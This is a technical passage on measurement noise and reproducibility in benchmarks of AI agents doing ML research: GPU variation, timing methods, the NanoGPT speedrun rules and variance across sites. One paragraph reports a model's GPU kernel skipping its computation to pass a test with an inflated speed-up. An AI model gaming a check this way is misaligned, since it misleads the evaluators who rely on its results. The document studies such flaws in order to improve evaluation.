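Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because traffic affects the provider's response times, but it did not measure this formally. If the effect is real, it should matter less in a 24-hour MLE-bench attempt, which spans both busy and quiet hours, than in a 40-minute task that falls entirely within one or the other.

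### Stopping the clock during waits

Inspect can exclude some delays from the time limit. Its "working limit" counts elapsed time minus time spent on failed or rate-limited model requests and on waiting for shared resources, such as a free container (UK AISI, *Errors and Limits*). The argument for this is that rate limits depend on the evaluator's contract and traffic rather than the agent's ability. A company can reserve hardware for testing its own model, but outside evaluators usually can't, so without this correction they may get lower scores for the same agent.

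The correction is incomplete, however. A request that succeeds after a long delay still counts in full toward the working limit, as does training time lost because other jobs are using the same machine. Retries also count with some model providers' software, because Inspect can't separate them from the successful request. Two models tested under the same limit may therefore have different amounts of delay counted against them.

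Stopping the clock while an agent waits for a model response is a more serious problem in training tasks, because a job can keep running in the background. For example, if an agent with a 10-hour limit starts a long training job and rate limits then block its requests for 30 minutes, stopping the clock gives the job 30 extra minutes. Pausing the job as well would avoid this, but it is difficult to pause GPU jobs reliably. A simpler rule is to stop the clock only when no job is running. The agent also needs to know how much time it has left, because otherwise it may rely on the machine's ordinary clock, which doesn't stop, and finish early.

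Stopping the clock can also leave out delays that a user would have to wait through. For example, an agent that sends ten times as many requests will hit the rate limit more often. The case for stopping the clock is stronger when the aim is to compare research ability between sites, provided that no training continues while the clock is stopped.

Other evaluators repeat or discard the affected runs. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of whether written instructions help agents, ran 256 attempts at once and repeated those that hit rate limits. It also preferred properly completed runs to those that timed out, which can favour slow agents if the agents themselves caused the timeouts. For research tasks, repeating a run may take a full day of GPU time.

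Discarding runs affects the score even if nobody repeats them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of all attempts and infrastructure errors end another 5.8%. Excluding those 5.8% raises the success rate to 53.1%, although, according to Anthropic, most of them would have failed anyway. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, including infrastructure failures. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs that the model provider or the infrastructure interrupted, but counts those in which the agent used up the memory. In one analysis, Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors. With that many missing, the result depends heavily on whether the errors affected all tasks and agents equally.

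### Signs of contention in the logs

The clearest sign of contention is a change in the time per training step, which should stay about the same when batches are the same size. If a job expected to take six hours at 0.5 seconds per step slows to 0.8 seconds after the first hour, it will take nine hours, and another job on the same machine is a likely cause. An overheated GPU or a move to longer texts can also slow training, so the evaluator needs to check whether the slowdown began when another job started.

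If the GPU is idle between training jobs, the agent is probably waiting for its language model or writing code. If GPU use repeatedly drops during training, the program is probably waiting for data, especially when the CPUs or the disk are fully busy. GPU use can also look high when jobs are competing for the card. Nvidia's usual measure is the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all, so a card shared by two jobs can show 100% while each job gets only half of its capacity.

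A program killed by the system typically exits with code 137. If its container was near the memory limit when the program was killed, the limit probably caused the kill. If the container was well below the limit, the host may have run out of memory because of other jobs, or someone may have stopped the program by hand. *AgentCgroup* reports rapid changes in memory use, so readings taken every ten seconds can miss the spike that caused the kill. The container's recorded peak is more reliable than its last reading.

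## Tasks scored by speed

In most research tasks, a slow or busy machine lowers the score by leaving the agent less time to work. When the score is the running time, the machine's speed also affects the score directly. Another job on the same hardware can then distort the score even if it runs only during the final timing.

In some of these tasks, the agent writes a kernel, a program that carries out one operation or a short chain of operations on a GPU. *KernelBench* (2025) contains 250 such problems, from single matrix multiplications to whole networks, and compares the agent's kernel with the ordinary PyTorch version. In other tasks, the agent has to speed up training code without making the model worse, or reach a target loss sooner, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small GPT-2 on eight H100s. Autoresearch instead fixes the training time and scores the loss.

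The usual score is the speed-up, which is the starting code's running time divided by the running time of the agent's version. A speed-up of 1.10 means the starting code takes 10% longer to run than the agent's version.

### A baseline from another machine

Suppose the starting code takes 300 seconds on machine A and 318 seconds on machine B. An agent works on B, and its version takes 288 seconds there. An evaluator who uses a stored baseline from A calculates a speed-up of 300/288 = 1.04. Timing the starting code on B as well gives 318/288 = 1.10, which is the correct figure because both times come from the same machine. If B is slower than A by the same proportion for all code, the agent's version would take about 272 seconds on A, and the speed-up there would also be 1.10.

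Swapping the machines makes unchanged code appear faster. The stored baseline is now 318 seconds, measured on B, and the evaluator runs the starting code on A in 300 seconds, for a speed-up of 1.06. An agent that did nothing would therefore beat the one whose real improvement scored 1.04. An agent that made the code 4% slower would finish in 312 seconds on A and still score 1.02.

### Differences between GPUs of the same model

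Two GPUs of the same model can run the same program at different speeds. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran identical programs on more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing clusters. The speed of a matrix multiplication varied by 5% to 9% within each cluster, and the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

Much of the variation comes from power limits. A GPU adjusts its clock frequency to keep its power use below a limit, which is 300 watts for the V100. Small manufacturing differences cause some chips to reach the limit at a lower frequency than others. On one cluster, two V100s at the same average temperature ran at 1,327 and 1,440 MHz, and the multiplication took 8% longer on the slower one. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures but not the range of speeds.

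These percentages are larger than the difference between two typical GPUs. Sinha and colleagues measure variation as the distance between the whiskers of a box plot, which is four times the spread of the middle half of the GPUs. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, a variation of 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%, and two GPUs chosen at random differ by about 1.7% on average.

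Differences between GPUs persist across runs. Sinha and colleagues found that the same GPU typically varied by less than 0.5% between runs on two V100 clusters, but by 6% on a cluster of AMD GPUs. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs for matrix multiplication were also outliers when training ResNet-50. Repeating a test on one slow GPU therefore gives a consistent but misleading result, just as repeating it at one site does not remove a site effect.

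A job that uses several GPUs usually waits for the slowest one at every step. In the ResNet-50 test, speeds varied by 14% with one GPU and by 22% with four. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), users who requested four GPUs on these clusters would have received a slower one 22% to 50% of the time, depending on the cluster.

Newer GPUs vary by similar amounts. *PRISM* (2025) reports variation of 1.6% to 14% between GPUs for matrix multiplication on production clusters with V100s, A100s, H100s and H200s. It also reports variation of 1% to 6.5% over time on a representative GPU. *GEM* (2026) timed language models as they generated text and found that the gap between the fastest and slowest GPUs in one machine widened as the batch size grew, probably because larger batches use more power.

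Whole clusters can also differ in speed. Nvidia says it routinely sees clusters run the same training job 8% to 12% slower than its reference design, even with identical systems. The figure comes from a post about a programme for improving partners' clusters, so it may not be typical of clusters in general. The 6% gap between machines A and B would be ordinary between two clusters, though unusual between two random V100s.

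### How to time a GPU program

Badly designed timing code can produce larger errors than the choice of GPU. When a Python program starts a GPU operation, the CPU queues the work and continues immediately. If the program reads the clock then, it measures only how long the queuing took. To time the operation itself, the program can either wait for the GPU to finish (synchronise) before reading the clock or use CUDA events, which are time stamps that the GPU records before and after the work.

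Timings can also include the delay in waking the program that is waiting for the GPU, which matters for kernels that finish in microseconds. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares one GPU workload written in three programming languages, found that this delay was about 130 microseconds. It made one version appear four times slower in its worst timings, although the kernel's speed hadn't changed. Running the kernel many times within each measurement and dividing the total time by the number of runs reduces the effect. For a kernel that takes 100 microseconds, a delay of 130 microseconds more than doubles a single timing but adds only 1.3% to the average of 100 launches.

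The first few runs are often slow because the software is still loading or compiling kernels, trying out different routines and filling its caches. Timing procedures therefore begin with warm-up runs that don't count. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) uses 50 warm-up runs, followed by ten rounds of 200 timed runs. *The FM Agent* (2025) raised KernelBench's warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and its timed runs from 10 to 128. A fixed number of warm-up runs may be too small for some programs, so *SWE-Opt* (2026) continues the warm-up until the most recent timings vary by less than a set percentage.

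Warm-up runs can also make a kernel look too fast. If every run uses the same input, part of the data may still be in the GPU's cache from the previous run, whereas in real training it would come from slower memory. Some evaluators therefore clear the cache before each timed run.

Whether to count compilation time depends on how people will use the code. A company that compiles a program once and runs it for weeks can ignore five minutes of compilation, but someone who changes the code before every short run has to wait each time. If compilation isn't timed, an agent can also improve its score by using a very long compilation to make the run slightly faster.

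The order of the timings also matters. In one session for *What Irregularity Costs*, the GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If an evaluator runs the starting code 50 times and then the agent's version 50 times, a rise like that looks like an improvement in the code. Alternating the two versions, and changing which one goes first, spreads the drift over both. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) found that measurement order alone caused a 43% drift in memory-reading time, and randomising the order solved the problem.

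### Median or minimum

Evaluators also have to reduce many timings to one number. *KernelShift* (2026) uses the fastest of 50 samples. The argument for using the minimum is that interruptions from other programs can only add time, so the fastest run is closest to the code's undisturbed speed. But taking more samples makes an unusually fast one more likely, so the comparison is fair only if both versions of the code get the same number of samples. *KernelShift* uses the same settings for both.

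Taking the minimum time is risky when the unusual run is a fast one. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) launched each of its tests three times. The results usually agreed closely, with a median coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.4%. But in seven of 282 cases, two launches agreed to within 0.4% while the third differed by 9% to 19%, and in two of those seven the third was faster. Using the minimum in those two cases would have given a speed that the machine reached only once, while using the median would have excluded it. The median is safer for training runs that take minutes or hours, because they can be repeated only a few times.

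The noise also differs between programs. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a test of how well language models repair GPU code, launched each working program ten times. Half of the programs varied by less than 0.8%, but a tenth varied by more than 9.3%. If each version is launched ten times, the standard error of the speed-up is about 0.4% for a program with 0.8% noise and 4.2% for one with 9.3% noise. Ten launches are therefore enough to confirm a 4% improvement in the first program but too few to confirm it in the second. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which gives agents a checklist for optimising kernels, has them compare each gain with noise measured at the time on the same GPU, rather than with an earlier figure.

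### Software settings in the baseline

Running both versions on one machine doesn't help if the baseline uses slow settings. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench with H200 GPUs. KernelBench's usual baseline multiplies matrices in full 32-bit precision, although changing one PyTorch setting allows the faster TF32 format. A kernel that only turned on TF32 therefore looked like a large improvement.

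Changing that setting in the baseline made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems. On chains of several operations, it reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. When Zhang and colleagues also checked the kernels on more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed-up over all problems fell from 1.43 to 0.88. These checks caught kernels that skipped the work. For example, one of GPT-5.5's kernels was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It had passed the usual test with an apparent speed-up of 374 because the test inputs contain no negative numbers.

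An agent's work can be useful even when its average is below 1. GPT-5.5 still beat the faster baseline on about half of the problems, so a user could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest.

### The rules of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun community has dealt with many of these problems in public. The task is to train a model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The record fell from 45 minutes for the first entry in May 2024 to about 3 minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a further drop to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year.

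ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's guide from February 2025, contains the rules at that time. Entrants may change almost anything except the training and validation text, but they have to show that the average loss is no higher than 3.28 with a significance level of p < 0.01. Without this rule, an entrant could shorten the training until the average loss was slightly too high, run the script several times and submit a lucky result.

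Under this rule, an entrant who does more runs can pass with a slightly higher average loss, which takes fewer training steps and less time. If the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.0015, a standard t-test requires an average of about 3.2766 or lower with four runs, and 3.2790 or lower with 16. The February 2025 rules have no similar test for the training time.

Compilation also caused a dispute. The code takes around five minutes to compile on its first run, and this time doesn't count towards the record. One compiler option added about 25 minutes of untimed searching for faster kernels and cut training time by around 3 seconds. After the 21st record, the community banned extra compiler options. It also replaced each run's ten untimed warm-up training steps with an untimed warm-up on dummy data, which added another 0.85 seconds to the recorded time.

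Under the old rules, the 21st record took 2.933 minutes, 3.5 seconds faster than the 20th record's 2.992 minutes. Under the new rules, the 21st record took 2.997 minutes. Anyone who compared that time with the 20th record's old time would conclude that the change introduced in the 21st record made training slightly slower.

The gains have since become even smaller. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds by a group of Yale students, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. Two eight-GPU machines could easily differ by more than that. If single GPUs vary as the V100s did and each job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU, the average difference between two such machines is about 1%. Keller Jordan, who maintains the competition, checked the record on machines rented from Prime Intellect. Using the same provider makes times more comparable but doesn't guarantee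 equally fast GPUs.

Rented machines can have faults. In the forum thread *8xH100 training issue*, a user of the same provider reports that training steps normally took about 60 milliseconds, but one every few hundred steps took about 400. One such delay every 300 steps would add almost 2% to the total time, more than twice the gain of the 81.2-second record. This is a single user's report.

### The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark

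Zhao and colleagues turned the competition's first 21 records into 19 tasks for agents. The agent receives the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next, sometimes with hints that describe what the human programmers changed. Each program it tries may run for up to 60 minutes. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (*t*₁ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂)

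where *t*₁ is the time of the starting record, *t*₂ the time of the next human record and *t*ₐ the time of the agent's program. If the human programmers cut the time from 300 to 280 seconds and the agent reaches 290, it has recovered half. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a slower program gets a negative score.

A uniformly slow machine multiplies all three times by the same factor, which cancels. Mixing times from different machines can distort this score more than an ordinary speed-up ratio, because the denominator may be only a few seconds. If an evaluator uses the published times for records 20 and 21, which are 179.5 and 176.0 seconds, but tests the agent on a machine that is 2% slower, an agent that reproduces record 21 perfectly takes 179.5 seconds and scores almost 0. On the first task, where the human time fell from 45 minutes to 31.4, a perfect reproduction with the same 2%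 slowdown would still score 0.95.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by timing each human record themselves, three times. Their times closely matched the published ones except at the PyTorch upgrade, which had cut the community's time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. They didn't know which PyTorch version the earlier records had used, so they ran those records with the newer version, and the gain disappeared.

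Random noise is still a problem for the smallest gains. If timings have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the fastest of 20 equally good programs will on average look 0.9% faster than it is. On record 20, an agent that has improved nothing would therefore appear to save 1.7 seconds, almost half the gain of record 21. An evaluator can remove this bias by timing the chosen program again. Averaging over 19 tasks also reduces the effect, since an error of 0.5 on one task moves the overall score by less than 0.03.

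The agents' results were too low for timing noise to be the main explanation. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when it had pseudocode of the changes and 46% with all the hints. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### Speed-ups on another type of GPU

A speed-up ratio is comparable across machines only if switching machines changes the speed of every operation by the same factor. Switching between types of GPU doesn't do this, because a training step spends time on both arithmetic and moving data to and from memory, and a new GPU generation may speed up one much more than the other.

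In an invented example, the starting code on GPU A spends 60 seconds on arithmetic and 40 on moving data. GPU B is three times as fast at arithmetic but only 1.5 times as fast at moving data. One agent halves the data movement, for instance by fusing several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't go back to memory. Another agent removes a third of the arithmetic:

| | Time on GPU A | Speed-up on A | Time on GPU B | Speed-up on B |
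|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 100 s | | 46.7 s | |
| Half the data movement | 80 s | 1.25 | 33.3 s | 1.40 |
| A third less arithmetic | 80 s | 1.25 | 40.0 s | 1.17 |

The two agents tie on A, but the first is clearly ahead on B, where data movement takes up more of the time. Fusion is an example of this dependence in practice, as Zhang and colleagues note that it speeds up a program only where memory traffic is the bottleneck.

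The speed-up ratio doesn't fully cancel differences between GPUs, even those of the same model. Sinha and colleagues found that performance varied by only 1% for PageRank, which is limited by memory speed, but by 9% for matrix multiplication on the same cluster. A low clock frequency slows a card's arithmetic but not its memory reads. The resulting error is small. If GPU A's arithmetic ran 8% slower in the example, the first agent's speed-up would fall from 1.25 to 1.24.

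Some improvements don't carry over to another GPU. The 19th speedrun record uses an 8-bit number format for part of the model, which the H100 can process at high speed but the older A100 can't. In *CUDABeaver*, 48 of the 232 working solutions could not complete the full repeated timing because they were incompatible with the available GPUs or failed to compile in the mode used for timing. An evaluator with a different type of GPU therefore has to time both versions again, and the resulting score applies to that type. An older copy of the speedrun guide at ecosyste.ms lists absolute times of 45 minutes for the first entry on eight H100s and 90 minutes on eight A100s.

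Counting training steps instead of seconds removes the machine's speed from the score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares agents by step count on a version of the speedrun with a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Grok 4.6 reached 3,220 steps, about 10% of the human improvement. The count is the same on any GPU, apart from random variation in the loss. However, a faster kernel doesn't improve it, and a change that reduces the number of steps counts as progress even if it makes each step slower.

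## Fixing the environment and measuring the noise that remains

Step counts suit only a few research tasks. For the rest, the evaluator has to keep the environment constant and measure the remaining variation. The procedure has four stages: fix and record the environment, check it with a reference solution (fixed code with a known score), replay the agents' finished code, and run the whole agent in a second environment. The last two stages cost far more than the first two, so many evaluators will stop early.

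### The environment record

The record starts with the exact GPU model and its memory, since the A100 alone comes with 40 or 80 GB. It also gives the number of GPUs and how many jobs share each one. A container image fixes the libraries but not the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine and needs to be recorded separately. Identifying the image by its digest, a code calculated from its contents, is safer than using its name, because someone can later give the same name to a different image. Agents also install packages as they work, so a list of library versions at the end of each run shows whether different runs used the same software. The record should also include number formats such as TF32 and any deterministic settings.

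In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave every agent one 80 GB A100, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of main memory. They ran the language models on their own hardware, which avoids the rate limits of outside providers but requires access to the models' weights. A small tool let each agent look up its hardware, the current load and the time remaining.

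In one experiment, researchers ran three copies of the agent on the same machine and noted the risk of contention. The medal rate was 52.4%, compared with 55.7% for a single copy, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The result combines any benefit of the extra copies with any slowdown they caused. Logging the time per training step would help separate the two.

For the language model, the record should include the provider, the exact version, typical response times, and the number of requests that the provider refused, cut off or left unanswered. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran several open models through different providers on a test of 198 science questions, and every model's score varied between providers. Some providers refused requests, sent empty answers, or cut answers off below the advertised length. Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in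 results. It considers the effect of the execution environment moderate compared with the scaffold's effect. But its examples are mostly question-answering and coding tests, so it may understate how much the environment matters when agents train models.

### Memory limits and the clock

Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on a cluster, has separate settings for the memory it guarantees to a container and the limit it enforces. If only the limit is set, Kubernetes normally uses the same value for the guarantee, according to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*. An evaluator who sets only a limit for each task therefore gets a container with no headroom above its guaranteed memory. This configuration caused most of the infrastructure errors on Anthropic's cluster.

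A program that reaches the processor limit slows down instead of stopping, so a low limit can reduce the number of experiments without leaving an error in the log. GPUs have no headroom, because Kubernetes requires their guaranteed amount and limit to be equal.

Anthropic recommends that suites specify both the guaranteed memory and the kill limit for every task. The limit should be far enough above the guaranteed amount that a brief spike doesn't end a run, but close enough that the extra memory doesn't make the task easier. An evaluator can choose the limit by running the suite with it set at the guaranteed amount and again at higher values, then picking one at which the scores still agree within noise. On Terminal-Bench, three times the recommended values met this condition. Anthropic expects this factor to differ between suites and asks evaluators to report it.

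But "within noise" is a weak condition, because it is easier to meet with fewer runs. A stricter test is to choose a margin in advance, say 2 points, and require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside it. If a suite's average score has a standard deviation of 6.3 points between complete passes, this test takes about 55 passes at each limit, even if the two averages turn out exactly equal. That is too many for most research suites. An option that needs fewer runs is to log peak memory in a few pilot runs and set the kill limit above nearly all the peaks.

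Headroom also depends on the other containers on the same host. Kubernetes places containers according to their guaranteed amounts, so a host with 512 GB has room for ten containers guaranteed 48 GB each. If the kill limit is 144 GB, four containers using that much would exceed the host's memory, and the system may then end runs that are still below their own limits. The record should therefore include the number of containers per host.

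The record has to state which delays count toward the time limit. Background training can continue during waits that Inspect's working limit doesn't count, so UK AISI's *Setting Limits* advises always adding an ordinary time limit. In a research task limited to 24 working hours and 26 clock hours, a background training job could gain at most two hours.

### Checks with a reference solution

A record only shows what the environment should be, so the evaluator also runs a reference solution to check how the environment behaves. This is a fixed training script that the evaluator runs on every machine in use before the evaluation, at regular intervals during it and once at the end. The script's running time reveals changes that could cause a budget effect, and its score reveals changes that could cause an outcome effect.

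The tolerance comes from repeated runs before the evaluation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) put the cost of running every combination of agent and method three times at about $7,500, so it repeated all eight baseline settings but only some of the others. Three runs give a poor estimate of noise, though. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation may be from half to six times the estimate. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

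Suppose ten runs of an image-classification script take 62 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and reach an average accuracy of 0.842, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Another run on an unchanged machine has a 99% chance of falling within about 3.4 standard deviations of the average, so the tolerances are 60 to 64 minutes for time and 0.832 to 0.852 for accuracy. If a later check takes 69 minutes and reaches 0.841, something is slowing the machine. If it takes 62 minutes and reaches 0.815, a library or the data may have changed.

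Even on a stable machine, 24 checks of one quantity at this level produce at least one false alarm about a fifth of the time, so the evaluator should repeat a failed check before acting on it. If the failure is confirmed, the evaluator should repeat all attempts made since the last successful check, whatever their scores. An evaluator who sets the tolerance after seeing the scores can too easily excuse a fault that helped a favoured agent.

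A statistical tolerance can also be stricter than necessary. *SlowLab* (2026), a test in which agents plan a year of simulated growing experiments, sets the smallest difference its researchers care about at 2 euros per square metre. An evaluator of research tasks can likewise base a tolerance on the smallest score difference that matters. The agent MARS gained about 5.7 percentage points in its medal rate per doubling of its time. At that rate, a 3% slowdown would lower the medal rate by about 0.2 points and a 10% slowdown by about 0.8, so a tolerance of 3% on running time would be strict enough for most purposes.

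The script should use the parts of the machine that the agents use. A script that keeps all its data in GPU memory won't detect a busy disk or too few processor cores. The script also makes no calls to a language model, so the evaluator has to time those calls separately, for instance by sending the same short request every hour. Even several scripts use little compute compared with the agents' attempts. Twenty-four one-hour checks take 24 GPU-hours, while nine attempts at each of 20 day-long tasks take 4,320.

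### Replaying finished code

Rerunning an agent's finished code several times on the original machine, with no time limit, shows how much training alone makes the result vary. Repeating these runs on another machine then shows whether the average shifts. Coakley and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, but with programs taken from a library of examples instead of written by an agent.

The evaluator should compare replays on the second machine with replays on the first, not with the agent's original score. The original score probably includes some luck from picking the best program, and the drop when a replay loses that luck would look like an effect of the new hardware. The replays also need different random seeds, because otherwise they repeat a single draw.

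Some code is hard to replay because it depends on files made by earlier scripts. In the runs of Brilliantov and colleagues, the agent worked in one long session and reused saved models from earlier attempts. The final script may load a model that took ten hours to train with a script that has since been changed or deleted. A replay has to include that training, so the scaffold needs to save every script that produced a file the final program uses.

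*SlowLab* replayed 12 whole agent sessions on a different host by feeding in the language model's recorded replies. The results matched bit for bit because the simulator is deterministic. In a replay of GPU training, the losses would soon differ from those in the original session, and the recorded replies would no longer fit them.

If the submission is a model that generates text or takes actions, part of the variation comes from grading. Scoring the same weights again isolates this grading noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) rescored networks trained by reinforcement learning to solve small grid puzzles. Grading noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one type of network and 37% for another. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the network had learned the task was much less stable and changed for 8 of 30 networks.

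*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found more noise from grading than from training in most of its tests. Two gradings of one language model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most tests and by about 11 on a test with 50 tasks. Three nearly identical training runs differed by only 1.5 points on a 500-task test. This comparison is rough because it relies on three runs, one of which used a different learning rate.

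Replaying an agent's final program on another machine measures outcome effects but misses budget effects. The agent chose its model, image size and training time to suit the original machine. On a slower one, it would have run fewer experiments and perhaps submitted a different program.

### Running the whole agent in two environments

To measure both effects together, the evaluator runs the whole agent on the same tasks in two environments, with the same language model, scaffold and instructions. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment with six memory settings. Runs in the two environments should alternate, because a provider may change its model or slow down from one week to the next. If all the runs in one environment came first, such a change would look like an effect of the hardware.

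In an invented evaluation of 20 MLE-bench contests, an agent makes nine complete passes on an A100 and nine on a faster H100. Its average percentile rank is 61.4 on the A100 and 66.1 on the H100. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points between passes, the difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of

6.3 × √(2/9) = 3.0

The evaluator also takes the final code from one A100 pass and trains it five times on each machine. The code scores 0.3 points higher on the H100, with a standard error of 1.3. If the two effects add up, the budget effect is the remaining 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The faster GPU probably helped by giving the agent more time to work, but the data are also compatible with no budget effect. An experiment of this size detects a difference of about 8 points 80% of the time and often misses a difference of 3 points.

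Two environments are also too few to estimate reliably how much sites differ in general. Even if noise within each site is negligible, a standard deviation estimated from two sites could be more than twice the true value or less than a thirtieth of it. Coakley and colleagues cite analytical chemistry, where international bodies recommend repeating an experiment in at least eight laboratories. With eight sites, the true standard deviation would lie between about 0.7 and 2 times the estimate.

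### The variance of one site's average

The uncertainty of a suite's average depends on whether the tasks count as fixed. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a test of agents that try to improve themselves at scientific research, treats them as fixed and calculates the standard error as

(1/*N*) × √(Σ *vᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of tasks, *vᵢ* the variance between runs on task *i*, and *nᵢ* the number of runs on it. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't enter the formula, because every repeat uses the same tasks. If each of 20 tasks varies with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, the average of one complete pass varies by 28/√20, or about 6.3.

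Scores can vary much less between repeated runs on the same tasks than they would between different sets of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports that one unchanged agent solved between 8 and 11 of 58 tasks in ten public scorings. A range of three tasks across ten scorings suggests a standard deviation of about one task. The standard deviation would have been almost three tasks if every scoring had used 58 new tasks with the same average success rate.

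*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes variation within tasks, which more repeats reduce, from variation between tasks, which calls for more tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider set of tasks that a benchmark represents. A fixed set of tasks is enough for comparing environments, because the tasks are the same in each.

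The formula for runs at a single site leaves out the site effect. With the tasks held fixed, the variance of one site's average around the average for all comparable sites is

*S*² + *R*²/*n* + *T*²/(*n* × *m*)

where *S* is the standard deviation between sites, *R* the standard deviation between agent runs, and *T* the standard deviation from training the same code again. A run here means one pass through the whole suite. The agent makes *n* runs, and the evaluator trains the final code of each run *m* times. If each trained model gets one grading, *T* also includes the noise from grading.

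Suppose *S* is 3 points, *R* is 6 and *T* is 2. For nine runs with one training each, the variance is 9 + 36/9 + 4/9 = 13.4, so the standard error is 3.7. For 36 runs it is 9 + 36/36 + 4/36 = 10.1, which gives 3.2. Four times as many runs reduce the standard error by only half a point, and it can never fall below 3 at one site. Spreading the runs over several sites divides the first term by the number of sites:

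| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 9 runs at one site | 3.7 |
| 9 runs at one site, each final program trained five times | 3.6 |
| 36 runs at one site | 3.2 |
| 9 runs over three sites | 2.7 |
| 36 runs over four sites | 1.8 |

The nine scores from a single site have a standard deviation of √(36 + 4), or 6.3 points, so an evaluator with data from only that site would calculate a standard error of 2.1 instead of 3.7.

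Training the final program more than once hardly improves the estimate in this example. If an attempt takes 24 hours and training the final program takes 4, training it five times instead of once adds 16 hours, so nine such attempts take as long as 15 ordinary ones. At the same site, the random part of the standard error would be 2.0 points for the nine attempts and 1.6 for the 15. Replays are therefore more useful for locating the source of a difference than for making a score more precise.

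To estimate *S*, an evaluator needs several sites and has to correct for noise within each. If the sites' nine-run averages have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the variance of 13.4 includes 4.4 from runs and training. Subtracting this leaves 9, so *S* is 3 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* makes a similar correction when it separates differences between configurations from differences between runs. It also subtracts each task's average before combining tasks, because otherwise differences in difficulty would look like differences between configurations.

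### Comparing two models at one site

If two language models run in the same scaffold at the same site, a shift that affects both equally cancels in the difference. With nine runs each, the variance of the difference is

2 × (36/9 + 4/9) = 8.9

so the standard error is 3.0 points. If each model had run at a different site, it would be 5.2, because the two site effects would no longer cancel.

Real data can be even less conclusive. In *RecurSciBench*, the initial version of an agent called EvoScientist scored 0.5053 and an evolved version scored 0.5090, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) combines such errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. Here that gives a standard error of 0.0068 for the gain, almost twice the gain itself, which is 0.0037.

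Brilliantov and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They repeatedly draw a random set of each task's existing runs, in which some runs can repeat and others can be left out, and record how much the average changes. They also compare agents task by task. One search method led another by 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so they could not tell which was better. With only three runs per task, a simple bootstrap like this gives intervals about 18% too narrow, because resampling so few runs underestimates the real variation.

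Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs on a 500-task coding suite. Its power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found that about nine runs are needed to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. A research suite with 20 tasks and a standard deviation of 6.3 points would need about 70 runs of each model to detect a 3-point gain 80% of the time.

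The site effect doesn't cancel if the environment affects the models differently. For example, extra memory helped some of Anthropic's models more than others, and a slow GPU hurts a model that trains large networks more than one that tends to use decision trees. If the two models' site effects have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, the standard error of the difference in the example rises from 3.0 to 4.2. More runs at the same site would not remove the added error.

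The shift also doesn't cancel when it affects only one model, which can happen if one provider responds slowly or one model's runs land on the slower machines. Alternating the models on every machine and at every time of day prevents the uneven split across machines but doesn't correct for a slow provider. Anthropic also advises running an evaluation on several days to average out changes in load. It suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their configurations. That threshold comes from coding tests and may be too low for research tasks.

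### One standard machine, a correction, or several sites

Using one standard machine for every run is the simplest strategy and the best way to find out which agent does better on that machine. Brilliantov and colleagues put the price of 24 hours on an 80 GB A100 at $24 to $85, depending on the provider. Running 20 day-long tasks nine times each would therefore cost about $4,300 to $15,300 per agent, not counting the language model. The strategy doesn't show whether the ranking holds on other hardware, and the chosen GPU may become hard to rent.

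A shared cloud service is easier to arrange. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) ran all its agents on the cloud services Daytona and Modal to reduce the influence of local machines. However, a service may supply different processors on different days, so naming the service isn't a substitute for recording the environment.

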